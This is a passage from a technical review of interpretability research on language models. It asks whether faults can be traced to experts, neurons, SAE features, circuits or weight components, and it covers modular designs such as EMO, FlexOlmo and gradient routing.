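Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for specialization in the neurons inside the experts. They studied six models with nine groups of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. Some subjects appeared both as multiple-choice questions and as tasks that required a written answer. For each neuron and group, they calculated

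importance = ‖w‖ × √Σ(pa)²

where a is the neuron's value on a token, p is the router's weight for its expert (zero if the expert doesn't run), ‖w‖ is the length of the vector that the neuron writes, and the sum runs over all tokens. A neuron scores highly only if it is active, the router uses its expert, and its output is large.

The researchers divided each group's texts in half and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each half. In the six models, the two halves of a group shared 58–74% of their selected neurons on average, while different groups shared 15–24% and random selection would give about 6%. Part of the overlap between halves could arise because the same experts ran on both, so the researchers also drew neurons at random while keeping the number selected in each expert fixed. The observed overlap was 22–40 percentage points higher than in these random draws, so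 the texts consistently drew on particular neurons within the experts.

These neurons were spread unevenly across experts. The researchers looked for experts that held unusually many of the neurons selected for only one group, called exclusive neurons here. Suppose mathematics neurons make up 10% of all exclusive neurons in a layer but 30% of those in one expert. That expert has three times the expected share of mathematics neurons, but the other 70% of its exclusive neurons belong to other groups. In most of the models, experts with an unusually large share for a given group made up 13–18% of all experts but held 72–83% of the group's exclusive neurons. The router also used these experts more for that group than for the others, though in Qwen1.5-MoE the difference was less than four percentage points.

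The task's format also affected which neurons mattered. Multiple-choice questions and written-answer tasks on the same subject shared only about 35% of their selected neurons, compared with 61–67% for two halves of the same group. A neuron that looks like part of the model's medical knowledge may therefore matter only when the model chooses among four medical answers.

Zhou and colleagues also tracked neurons through training, which bears on the test of stability. Between neighbouring saved versions of OLMoE, the importance rankings of experts had a typical correlation of 0.99. For neurons, the figure was 0.94, and the changes accumulated until the correlation between the first and last versions was only 0.34. Neurons often changed in importance even when the router's use of experts barely changed. The rankings became much steadier after the model learned from example answers late in training.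 At least before that point, a record of what each expert does could go out of date without any visible change in routing.

### Whether the findings conflict

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they examined different text and measured different things.

| Study | Text examined | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues | Each expert's 40 strongest passages | Whether a label fits those passages |
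| Lasy and colleagues | Ordinary text | Which features predict that an expert will run |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | The last tokens of exam questions | Which experts get the most weight across subjects |
| Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick | Web text, mathematics and generated answers | Whether similar vectors use similar experts |
| Zhou and colleagues | Nine groups of text | Which neurons contribute most |

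A label drawn from an expert's strongest passages can be accurate even when the expert's workload as a whole is mixed. In OLMoE, each expert processes an eighth of all tokens on average, which is 250,000 of the 2 million that Herbst and colleagues used. The 40 strongest passages contain 1,280 tokens in total, about 0.5% of that workload, and both the label and its test come from those passages. An expert could close LaTeX brackets in all 40 and do many other things in the remaining 99.5%, and its label would still score 1.0.

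The strongest passages may still be the most important ones. Lasy and colleagues' method counts every selection of an expert equally, even when the expert's output is close to zero. Their mixed workloads could therefore include many tokens that the expert hardly affects. But many moderate contributions can matter more than a few large ones. Neither study measured how an expert's total contribution divides among its functions.

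Zhou and colleagues' results help explain how experts can have preferences without having a single subject. If an expert has many neurons for mathematics and some for law and medicine, the router may use it often for mathematics and still select it for the others. The expert would look like a specialist to someone who read its strongest mathematical passages, but like a generalist to someone who counted its tokens. This is my interpretation of the combined results, and no single experiment has shown it.

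Researchers still disagree about whether the expert is a useful unit. Herbst and colleagues think experts are coherent enough to describe in a sentence, though they don't claim that each has only one function. Lasy and colleagues needed descriptions that combined up to 45 features, and their best average score was only 0.60. The obvious test is to remove a labelled expert and see whether the model gets worse at the labelled task and little else. Herbst and colleagues recommend checking labels with ablations but did not do so.

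When tracing an error, the variety of work an expert does matters more than how specific its label is. The label describes what the expert does when it is most active. If the expert ran during a wrong legal answer, the error may have occurred on one of the many tokens where it was doing something else.

### Blocking experts

Li and colleagues blocked experts to see which facts the models became worse at recalling. They gave OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE prompts such as "The capital of Canada is the city of" and found the experts used most often for each kind of fact. They then blocked the top one, five or ten. They graded answers by mean reciprocal rank, in which a right answer scores 1 if the model ranks it first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

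| Kind of fact | Model | No experts blocked | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| | OLMoE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Language of a country | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| | OLMoE | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Colour inside a fruit | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| | OLMoE | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

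Blocking the most-used expert usually did little damage, so either it was less important than its frequency suggested or other experts could compensate. Blocking ten sometimes did a lot of damage, even though OLMoE has 1,024 experts. In Qwen1.5-MoE, performance on capitals held up when five experts were blocked but collapsed when ten were. An engineer who blocked only the first five would have concluded that none of these experts mattered much.

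The most-used experts were used for more than one kind of fact. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the same expert ranked first for capitals and birthplaces and second for languages. Li and colleagues suggest that this expert recognizes countries and similar entities, while later experts retrieve the particular answer. The results fit that account but don't establish it, because the researchers did not compare these losses with the effect of blocking random experts.

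Qwen1.5-MoE also has a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router's choice. When Li and colleagues left only the shared expert active, the right answer appeared among the model's top ten tokens 3% of the time. It never appeared with only the router's first choice at each layer, but it appeared 82% of the time with both, close to the normal 85%. Both were therefore necessary, and ablating just one would attribute nearly the whole result to it. The experiment can't show whether the shared expert does general work while the routed experts add details, because the scores would be the same either way.

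Blocking the standing committee also caused severe damage. Wang, Xu and colleagues set its members' weights to zero in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and redistributed the weight among the other experts. The share of correct exam answers fell from 39% to 12% when they did this in an early layer, 9% in a middle layer and 3% in a late one. In over a third of cases, the model gave no answer, compared with 3% before. Again, they did not test blocking other experts that receive as much weight, so the damage may come from removing most of a layer's usual output rather than a special function.

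The part of the text used for testing can also change the result. In the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only the 12 of 32 experts that were used most on one paragraph they had written. This increased the model's prediction error on prompts by less than 10% across four topics, but the error rose substantially when they also included the model's answers. Unrelated prompts often used the same experts in these layers, and differences appeared only as the model wrote its answer. An auditor who tested only prompts could therefore have approved removing experts that the model needed for its answers.

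Removing neurons across expert boundaries can have more selective effects. Zhou and colleagues removed half of the neurons from the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they used eleven kinds of text to choose which neurons to keep, the model's score on a programming test fell to 4%. When they used only the five kinds that required written answers, the model scored 66.8% with the same number of neurons and kept 80% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests. The broader selection had discarded too many of the neurons needed for programming.

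### Shapley values for Mixtral's experts

Blocking one group of experts at a time can miss how experts depend on one another. Dixit and colleagues therefore estimated Shapley values for all 256 experts in Mixtral-8x7B. An expert's Shapley value is its average contribution across many combinations of the other experts. The model's tasks were doing arithmetic with large numbers, identifying which of five languages a sentence was in, and naming the capitals of 20 countries.

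In the first six of the 32 layers, the same experts tended to contribute to every task. In the later layers, contributions were similar for related tasks, such as addition and subtraction, but differed sharply between arithmetic, languages and capitals. Dixit and colleagues conclude that later experts specialize by domain. This can be consistent with the Mixtral developers' finding that routing had little to do with topic, because an expert can receive text on every topic and still matter for only some tasks.

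Differences between layers could also explain this result. The researchers found that middle layers mattered most for arithmetic, while the first and last mattered most for capitals. Experts in different layers would therefore contribute differently to these tasks even if all eight experts in each layer did the same thing. To show that the experts themselves specialize, one would have to compare experts within a layer, after accounting for how much that layer matters to each task.

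One early expert was important across tasks. Removing it caused a 16% drop from an average accuracy of 87.8%, while removing the seven others in its layer made no significant difference. This expert nearly passes the test of exclusivity within its layer, since the others could not replace it. But it does poorly on coherence, because "needed for arithmetic, languages and capitals" is not a function that an engineer could check.

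Dixit and colleagues then used the arithmetic scores to choose which experts to remove before testing the model on school mathematics problems, of which it normally solved about 65%. Removing the lowest-ranked expert slightly improved accuracy. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked, more than a quarter of the total, reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-ranked one. Removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. The rankings therefore helped predict which experts the model could lose. The small improvement after removing the lowest-ranked expert also makes fault harder to assign. The router had been choosing an expert that made some answers worse, and those errors could be attributed to the expert's output or to the router's decision to use it.

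## Features and circuits as alternative units

Designers set the boundaries of heads, layers and experts before training. After training, researchers can look for units that match what the network learned. The main candidates are SAE features, circuits and components of the weights. These often have clearer functions than heads or experts, but a second search of the same network can produce different units, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to assign fault.

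### SAE features and random seeds

An SAE rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of many thousands. In a related method, He and colleagues replaced attention layers with thousands of simpler units, which can be quite precise. When they applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B with the prompt "36+62=", they found three units that carried the first number to the end of the prompt. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. If the third unit failed, 34 and 35 would also fit, so an engineer who saw the model add 34 and 62 instead would have good reason to check that unit.

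Researchers can rarely make such a precise diagnosis from attention heads. But the method takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to train a replacement for each layer. This is one reason Herbst and colleagues prefer to study whole experts.

The features also depend on chance. SAE training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same activations from Pythia-160M, in the same order, and changed only the seed. Each SAE had about 32,000 features. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total similarity. A similarity of 1 means that two features have the same direction, and 0 means that their directions are at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if its similarity to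 its partner was at least 0.7, both for the direction it reads from the activations and for the direction it writes back.

By this measure, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in the second SAE responded to short fragments of words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. An auditor who had trained only the second SAE could not have named the citation feature as the source of an error.

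Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more overlap between SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs, each with about 16,000 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of them, while a tenth reappeared in 5% or fewer. Some of the difference between the two studies' results may be due to their different models and SAE sizes, since Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs overlap less.

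The unstable features also mattered less to GPT-2's predictions. Switching off stable features did much more harm than switching off four times as many unstable ones, a ratio the researchers chose because unstable features are active less often. Many unstable features responded to surface patterns such as punctuation or parts of words.

Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same thing, just as a position on a map can be given by its distance north and east or by its distance north-east and south-east. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of the activations, although their individual directions differed. The researchers then built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but a feature in the plane reappeared only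 about a quarter of the time. An auditor might therefore reliably trace a fault to a region of the activations without being able to say which feature in it was responsible.

More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. An older type of SAE had just 0.3% unstable features, but it captured 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the newer type. Auditors who want repeatable features may have to accept a less complete account of the model.

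### Circuits and attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show how they led to an answer. Researchers look for this in an attribution graph, a map of how features influence one another and the output on one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, both from 2026, describe versions of the same procedure:

1. Researchers train a transcoder for each feed-forward network. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the network's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same vector.
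2. They run the prompt with the transcoders in place of the feed-forward networks and add back whatever the transcoders got wrong, so that the output stays the same.
3. They hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values for that prompt. The influence of one feature on another then becomes a matter of multiplication and addition.
4. They remove the weak connections, and people interpret what remains as a circuit.

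*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the model with transcoders matches the original only on the given prompt, because the corrections in the second step are specific to that prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) relies on human experts for the last step, so that step also involves judgement.

The interpretability company Goodfire used an attribution graph to find 18 "Lion King" neurons in Qwen3-32B. The model answered "Scar" to a riddle that required identifying Simba first. When the researchers removed the 18 neurons, it answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, accepts this as a real causal experiment but notes that it doesn't show whether all 18 neurons were necessary, or whether others could have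 done the same.

Yavuz studied these two-step questions in three smaller models. Each question had an intermediate answer, such as Simba, and a final answer, such as Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and set them to the values they had when the model answered only the first step. The model then preferred the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Changing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

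Twelve neurons have only 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. On the Lion King question, changing the preferred answer took four neurons in one model and seven and eight in the other two. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the answer. This was more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was low, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for low confidence after seeing some of the results. These tests compared the scores of the two answers, and Yavuz did not check the separate subsets in replies written by the models.

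A group of neurons can also pass the usual checks without carrying the information an analyst expects. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model depended on, and Yavuz found no evidence that this signal carried information about any particular city. An analyst who compared them only with random neurons could have blamed them when the model named the wrong capital.

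### Components of the weights

SAE features and attribution graphs describe the values that a network computes on particular texts. Parameter decomposition instead divides the weights that do the computing. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix W into a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ

Each part measures how much of the direction v is present in its input, and outputs u multiplied by that amount. For example, a part with v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 3) turns the input (2, 5) into (0, 6), because it multiplies u by the 2 and the 5 has no effect.

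There are endless ways to split a matrix like this, so the method adds requirements. The parts, plus a small remainder, must add up to the original weights. Each part should be simple, and the network should need as few as possible on any one input. Removing any combination of the unneeded parts should also leave the output unchanged. Suppose one part adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing either one alone changes the score by 3, but removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed all the supposedly unneeded parts together would not detect their effects. During training, the method therefore searches for the combinations of removals that change the output most.

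The researchers applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 parts in use across the model, and about 205 of them mattered for a typical token. Many of these parts crossed the boundaries that the model's designers had drawn. One attention head looked like an ordinary previous-token head, but the previous-token behaviour came from a pair of parts that spanned several heads.

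Engineers can also target these parts for repair. The researchers found several parts that were active mainly at the start of emoticons, and changed the output of one so that the model tended to complete emoticons with the "o" of a surprised face. The edit had limited effects on other text, which is some evidence that a behaviour can be changed separately. However, a standard retraining method using 947 examples did better, and the researchers had chosen a behaviour that seemed to have its own parts. Engineers may not need to decompose a whole model for such a repair, because *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) shows how to recover only the parts that process a chosen set of texts, with much less computation.

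Finding all the parts behind an answer is harder. Given "< u , v", the model predicted a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues found a tidy graph of 14 parts using a weak check, which removed all the unneeded parts together, but the graph failed completely under the stricter check. The weak check also suggested that the prediction did not depend on certain attention parts in the second layer, since the probability stayed close to 1 without them. But removing those parts from the full model cut the probability from 0.547 to 0.015, so an analyst who trusted the weak check would have ruled out parts that the model relied on heavily.

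One step earlier, after "u", the strict graph for predicting a closing bracket contained 162 parts. A fault in any of them might spoil the prediction, so an engineer would still have many parts to check.

The decomposition itself is incomplete. When only the parts marked as needed were switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The parts also changed with the random seed. The average similarity between a part and its closest match in another run was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. A part's similarity is the product of its two directions' similarities, which averaged about 0.5 each, so 0.28 is less bad than it looks, but it is still far from 1. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that there may be many equally good decompositions rather than one correct set of parts.

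### Two explanations of the same network

Researchers can list every possible explanation of a very small network, though not of a language model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. This table shows the intermediate steps for two of the several ways to compute XOR.

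| Inputs | At least one is 1 | Both are 1 | Only the first is 1 | Only the second is 1 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm computes "at least one" and "both", and outputs 1 when the first is true and the second is false. The other computes "only the first" and "only the second", and outputs 1 when either is true. Suppose the network develops a fault and outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. An analyst who believes the first description would say the "both" step failed to respond, while one who believes the second would say one of the "only" steps responded when it should not have.

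Méloux and colleagues found that looking inside a network often does not settle which algorithm it implements. They took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps of each. To test a match, they changed the neurons' values and checked that the output changed as it would under that algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

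They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from parts of the network, and found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly by themselves. These circuits had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each as a series of logical steps, or 45,543 in total. These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, since two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. But most of the explanations were incompatible by the researchers' definition, because they gave different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

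Widening the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off at about four functions. Language models learn a huge variety of tasks, so they might have fewer interpretations than these small networks suggest. But the separate groups of neurons that Yavuz found show that real language models do have alternative interpretations.

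Researchers may not be able to tell which part of a network failed. Two auditors investigating the same wrong answer could each find a small group of neurons whose alteration corrects it, and each could confirm that altering random neurons does not. If the two groups have no neuron in common, the usual checks give no reason to prefer one report to the other, even though neither auditor has made a mistake.

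### Whether there has to be one right explanation

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation only needs to help people predict and control a system. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defends a version of this view, treating an explanation as a simpler model that answers chosen questions about the network, such as what would happen if someone changed a neuron.

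This is a good reply for repairs. If either auditor's change corrects the answer without side effects, the engineer can use whichever is easier. But accepting this reply means giving up the idea that one group was at fault. The engineer also still needs to test the repair on new inputs, because two explanations that predict the same results for every intervention tried so far may predict different results for the next one.

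Another reply is that different circuits may be versions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. Circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections, so they looked specialized. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small models that used separate mechanisms for two rules.

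The two auditors might therefore agree that copying had failed even if they named different connections. Their agreement would make it easier to describe the fault, but not to decide which part to blame. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly built new SAEs from features that recurred across seeds, with little loss of accuracy. Both procedures make an auditor's findings more repeatable, but a part that appears in only a few runs could still have contributed to a particular error.

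Stricter causal tests can rule out some explanations. Yavuz's substitution test counts against blaming the constant neurons for a wrong capital, and the graph of 14 parts failed the strict check by Bushnaq and colleagues. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that researchers can overstate a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points if they keep all the outgoing connections of its components instead of only the selected ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest going further and requiring an explanation to account for every internal state, with causal evidence for anything it leaves out. They doubt that preferring simpler explanations would be enough, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different account.

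The value of such tests depends on why the explanations differ. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes cases where the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations from cases where the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient. Better evidence can settle the first kind of disagreement. In the second, more targeted interventions would reveal several mechanisms, but each auditor would still be right about the one they found.

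## Networks built to have separable modules

Even if an ordinary trained network has no single correct division into parts, engineers can choose the parts before training and make the network keep to them. Developers have built language models in which they can run only the expert modules for one subject, remove one organization's contribution, or delete much of what the model learned about virology. These parts are closer to units of responsibility than most of the parts researchers have found in ordinary models, but removing one is easier than showing that it was at fault.

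"Modular" can describe either a network's wiring or its division of work. A network has structural modularity if its units form groups with dense connections inside them and few between them. It has functional specialization if each group does its own sub-task independently of the others. Even a network wired in separate blocks often doesn't divide its work between them.

### Two modules and two digits

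*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) tested this expectation on a network with an obvious best division of labour. The network has two modules of 100 neurons each. Every neuron connects to all the others in its own module, but only a fraction p of the possible connections between the modules exist. Each module receives a picture of one handwritten digit. The network should output the first digit if both are even or both are odd, and the second digit otherwise, so the right answer for 0 and 3 is 3.

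To solve the task, each module needs only one bit of information from the other: whether the other's digit is odd or even. The tidy solution is for each module to recognize its own digit and pass on whether it is odd or even.

The researchers measured structural modularity with Q, a standard score in network science. Q is the share of connections that lie inside modules, minus the share that random wiring would put there. For every n² connections inside a module of n neurons, pn² lead out of it, so the share inside is 1/(1 + p). Random wiring would put half of the connections inside, which gives

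Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1/2)(1 − p)/(1 + p)

Q is 0 when every possible connection between the modules exists. It approaches 0.5, the maximum for two equal modules, as those connections disappear.

Functional specialization has no standard score, so Béna and Goodman designed three measures:

- Bottleneck: they passed each module's output through just five neurons, froze the trained network, and retrained only the final connections to name one of the digits. A specialized module should make this possible for its own digit but not for the other.
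- Weight mask: they searched for the 5% of the network's weights that were best at recognizing one digit, and counted how many were in each module.
- Correlation: they kept one digit the same, varied the other, and checked how similar each module's activity remained.

They converted each result into a score:

specialization = (own digit − other digit)/(own digit + other digit)

For example, a module that allows 90% accuracy on its own digit and 30% on the other scores 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. A fully specialized module scores 1, and a module that treats both digits alike scores 0.

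| p | Connections in each direction | Q | Functional specialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 1,800 | 0.35 | Little or none on any measure |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.41 | Starts to rise substantially on the weight-mask measure |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.49 | Starts to rise on the other two measures |

At p = 0.18, the modularity measure Q is 70% of its maximum. A wiring diagram would show two distinct blocks, but the blocks hardly divide the work between them. Even 100 connections in each direction are far more than the modules need to exchange one bit.

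Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, repeated the experiment with modules of 25 neurons and some new measures, including ablation. Specialization was again weak even when Q was above 0.4. They also looked for conditions that encourage specialization, and found that separable inputs do. Specialization fell when the two digits matched more often, because knowing one digit then revealed a lot about the other. It rose when the modules instead received letters from two different sets.

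Modules also specialized more when the researchers reduced the number of neurons or the number of connections between modules. When both modules saw both digits, module size mattered most. If neither module was large enough to recognize both digits, they had to divide the task.

A module's role could even change while the network processed a single input, which took several time steps. In networks with many connections, specialization collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate. In another test, the digits appeared at different times. While only one digit was visible, both modules began to specialize in it, and the second module switched to its own digit only when that digit appeared.

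These networks are tiny, and Béna and Goodman acknowledge that such a simple task might discourage specialization. But *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) describes a similar gap between structure and function in image classifiers. An earlier method concentrated a network's weights inside preset groups of neurons. This reduced accuracy, and the groups did not take on meaningful roles.

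Rossigneux and Haroun instead made the groups compete, so that in each layer they modified, only the group that responded most strongly to a picture stayed active. Training rewarded both a clear winner and even use of the groups. On pictures of 100 kinds of object, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Objects in the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same group about three times as often as they would by chance.

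In another version, all the groups stayed active throughout training. These groups also specialized, but they came to rely on one another and did not work well alone. A part can therefore be coherent without being separable if it never has to work without the others during training.

### EMO and the experts for a subject

EMO, a language model from May 2026, applies a similar idea to a mixture of experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min (*EMO*, 2026) reasoned that the tokens in a document usually share a subject, so they should also share experts. Each layer has 128 experts and uses eight for each token. During training, EMO averages the router's probabilities over the whole document and restricts its tokens to a pool of the experts with the highest averages.

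Suppose a layer has three experts, the pool holds two, and each token uses one. For a document of three tokens, the router gives these probabilities:

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

The document's pool contains experts 1 and 2, so token 3, which would otherwise have gone to expert 3, has to use expert 2. Nobody labels the documents by subject. The size of the pool varies randomly between documents so that the finished model can work with subsets of its experts of many sizes. The designers also had to calculate the load-balancing penalty over many documents so that it would not conflict with the shared pools.

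The researchers tested EMO on subjects such as physics and history. For each subject, they used a few example questions to find the most relevant experts and removed the rest. They compared EMO with a standard model that had the same architecture and training data. With 25% of the experts left, EMO's accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point and the standard model's by about 10. With 12.5% left, the drops were about 3 and 15 points.

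The design has a small cost when all the experts are available:

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang, Bhagia and Min say the two models perform equally well overall. This is fair for the multiple-choice tests but a little generous for the others, since the 1.9-point loss in mathematics is about 14% of the standard model's score.

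EMO's experts also divide text by subject, which ordinary experts mostly don't. The researchers clustered tokens by which experts the router favoured. The clusters corresponded to subjects such as health, US politics and film reviews in EMO, but to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles in the standard model. For comparison, *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) reports that the apparent modularity of the experts in Command A+, a much larger model, mostly disappeared in a causal test.

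The tests on EMO show that a group of experts is sufficient for a subject, but not that it is necessary. If 32 of the experts in each layer can answer physics questions, some of the other 96 might too. Wang, Bhagia and Min propose switching off the experts for gambling or adult content in products for children, but this would fail if the remaining experts could produce the same content. They also suggest checking which experts run. For example, if a model relied on its creative-writing experts to answer a mathematics question, a developer might want to look at the answer more closely.

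Repairing a group of experts separately has only partly worked so far. In a preliminary test, the researchers retrained a group of 32 separately and then put it back into the full model. The full model improved, but it did not perform as well as the retrained group had by itself.

### FlexOlmo and experts from different owners

FlexOlmo is a language model designed for organizations that want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, let each organization train its own expert and then combine the experts into one model:

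1. Every data owner receives the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens of web text.
2. The owner copies the public model's feed-forward networks to create a new expert, and places it alongside the originals.
3. The owner trains the new expert on the closed data, along with a vector that the router uses to score it. Everything else stays frozen.
4. The developers put all the experts and their vectors into one model, with no joint training.

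The experts work together because each owner trained their expert alongside the same frozen public model. In a smaller test with four experts, the average score was 46.7 when experts were trained to coordinate this way and 38.8 when they were not.

Each expert's vector starts as an average summary of its owner's documents, so the mathematics expert tends to get a high score when the text is mathematical. The developers add an expert by adding its vector to the router, and remove it by deleting the vector. But during training, each owner can compare their expert only with the public one. Shi and colleagues therefore subtract a fixed amount from each new expert's score, so that it has to outscore the public expert by a margin.

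The full model has eight experts: the public one and seven trained on news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. These datasets stood in for closed data. Across 31 tasks, the average score rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4, a relative gain of about 24%, although Shi and colleagues report 41%. About half of the gain came from mathematics, where the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5, and coding, where it rose from 1.1 to 17.2.

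Keeping the data separate gave a moderately lower score than training jointly on all of it. In the test with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8 after some extra tuning of the router. A model trained jointly on all the same data scored 51.5, but took twice as much computation. Joint training with the same amount of computation as FlexOlmo, and therefore half the data, scored 46.3.

### What removing an expert guarantees

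If a data owner withdraws from FlexOlmo, the developers can delete the owner's expert and its vector without retraining. No other expert learned from that owner's data, so Shi and colleagues say that deleting the expert is guaranteed to remove the data's influence. When they removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

The guarantee covers the influence of a dataset, not the information in it. If a newspaper withdraws its articles, the model may still have learned the same facts from web pages or Reddit posts, and it may keep much of its skill at writing news. The public model already scored 76.0 on that task, compared with 77.7 for the news expert alone and 80.7 for the full model. So a user who gets a false news report from FlexOlmo cannot assume that the news expert produced the error.

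The extra router tuning slightly weakens the guarantee. A classifier is first trained to recognize public documents that resemble an owner's closed data, and the developers then tune all of the experts' vectors on the documents it selects. If they later delete one expert, the remaining vectors still reflect a selection of documents that depended on its data. Owners who want a strict guarantee can skip this step and lose little performance, since the model averaged 51.3 without it.

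Removal also can't protect data from someone who has already copied the expert. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, gave models the first 32 tokens of each, and checked whether any of ten attempts closely reproduced the text that followed. The success rates were:

| Model | Documents reproduced |
|---|---|
| Public model, which had not been trained on the mathematics data | 0.1% |
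| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |
| Model trained on the mathematics data alone | 1.6% |

The public model's rate is above zero because some texts are predictable enough for a model to complete without having seen them. Shi and colleagues consider the risk small but advise owners of sensitive data to use differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can reveal about any one document.

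### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

FlexOlmo keeps datasets apart by training on them separately. Other researchers train one model on all the data but control which weights each text can change. Ordinary training calculates a gradient for every weight, which shows how to change that weight to reduce the model's error. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks some of these gradients depending on the text. For example, researchers can let documents about virology change only a small region of the network, then delete that region after training.

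In an early demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of digits into 32 numbers and rebuild the pictures from them. They let the digits 0 to 4 shape only the first 16 numbers, and the digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. To check the separation, they trained another network to rebuild the pictures from the last 16 numbers alone. It succeeded for 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same blur every time.

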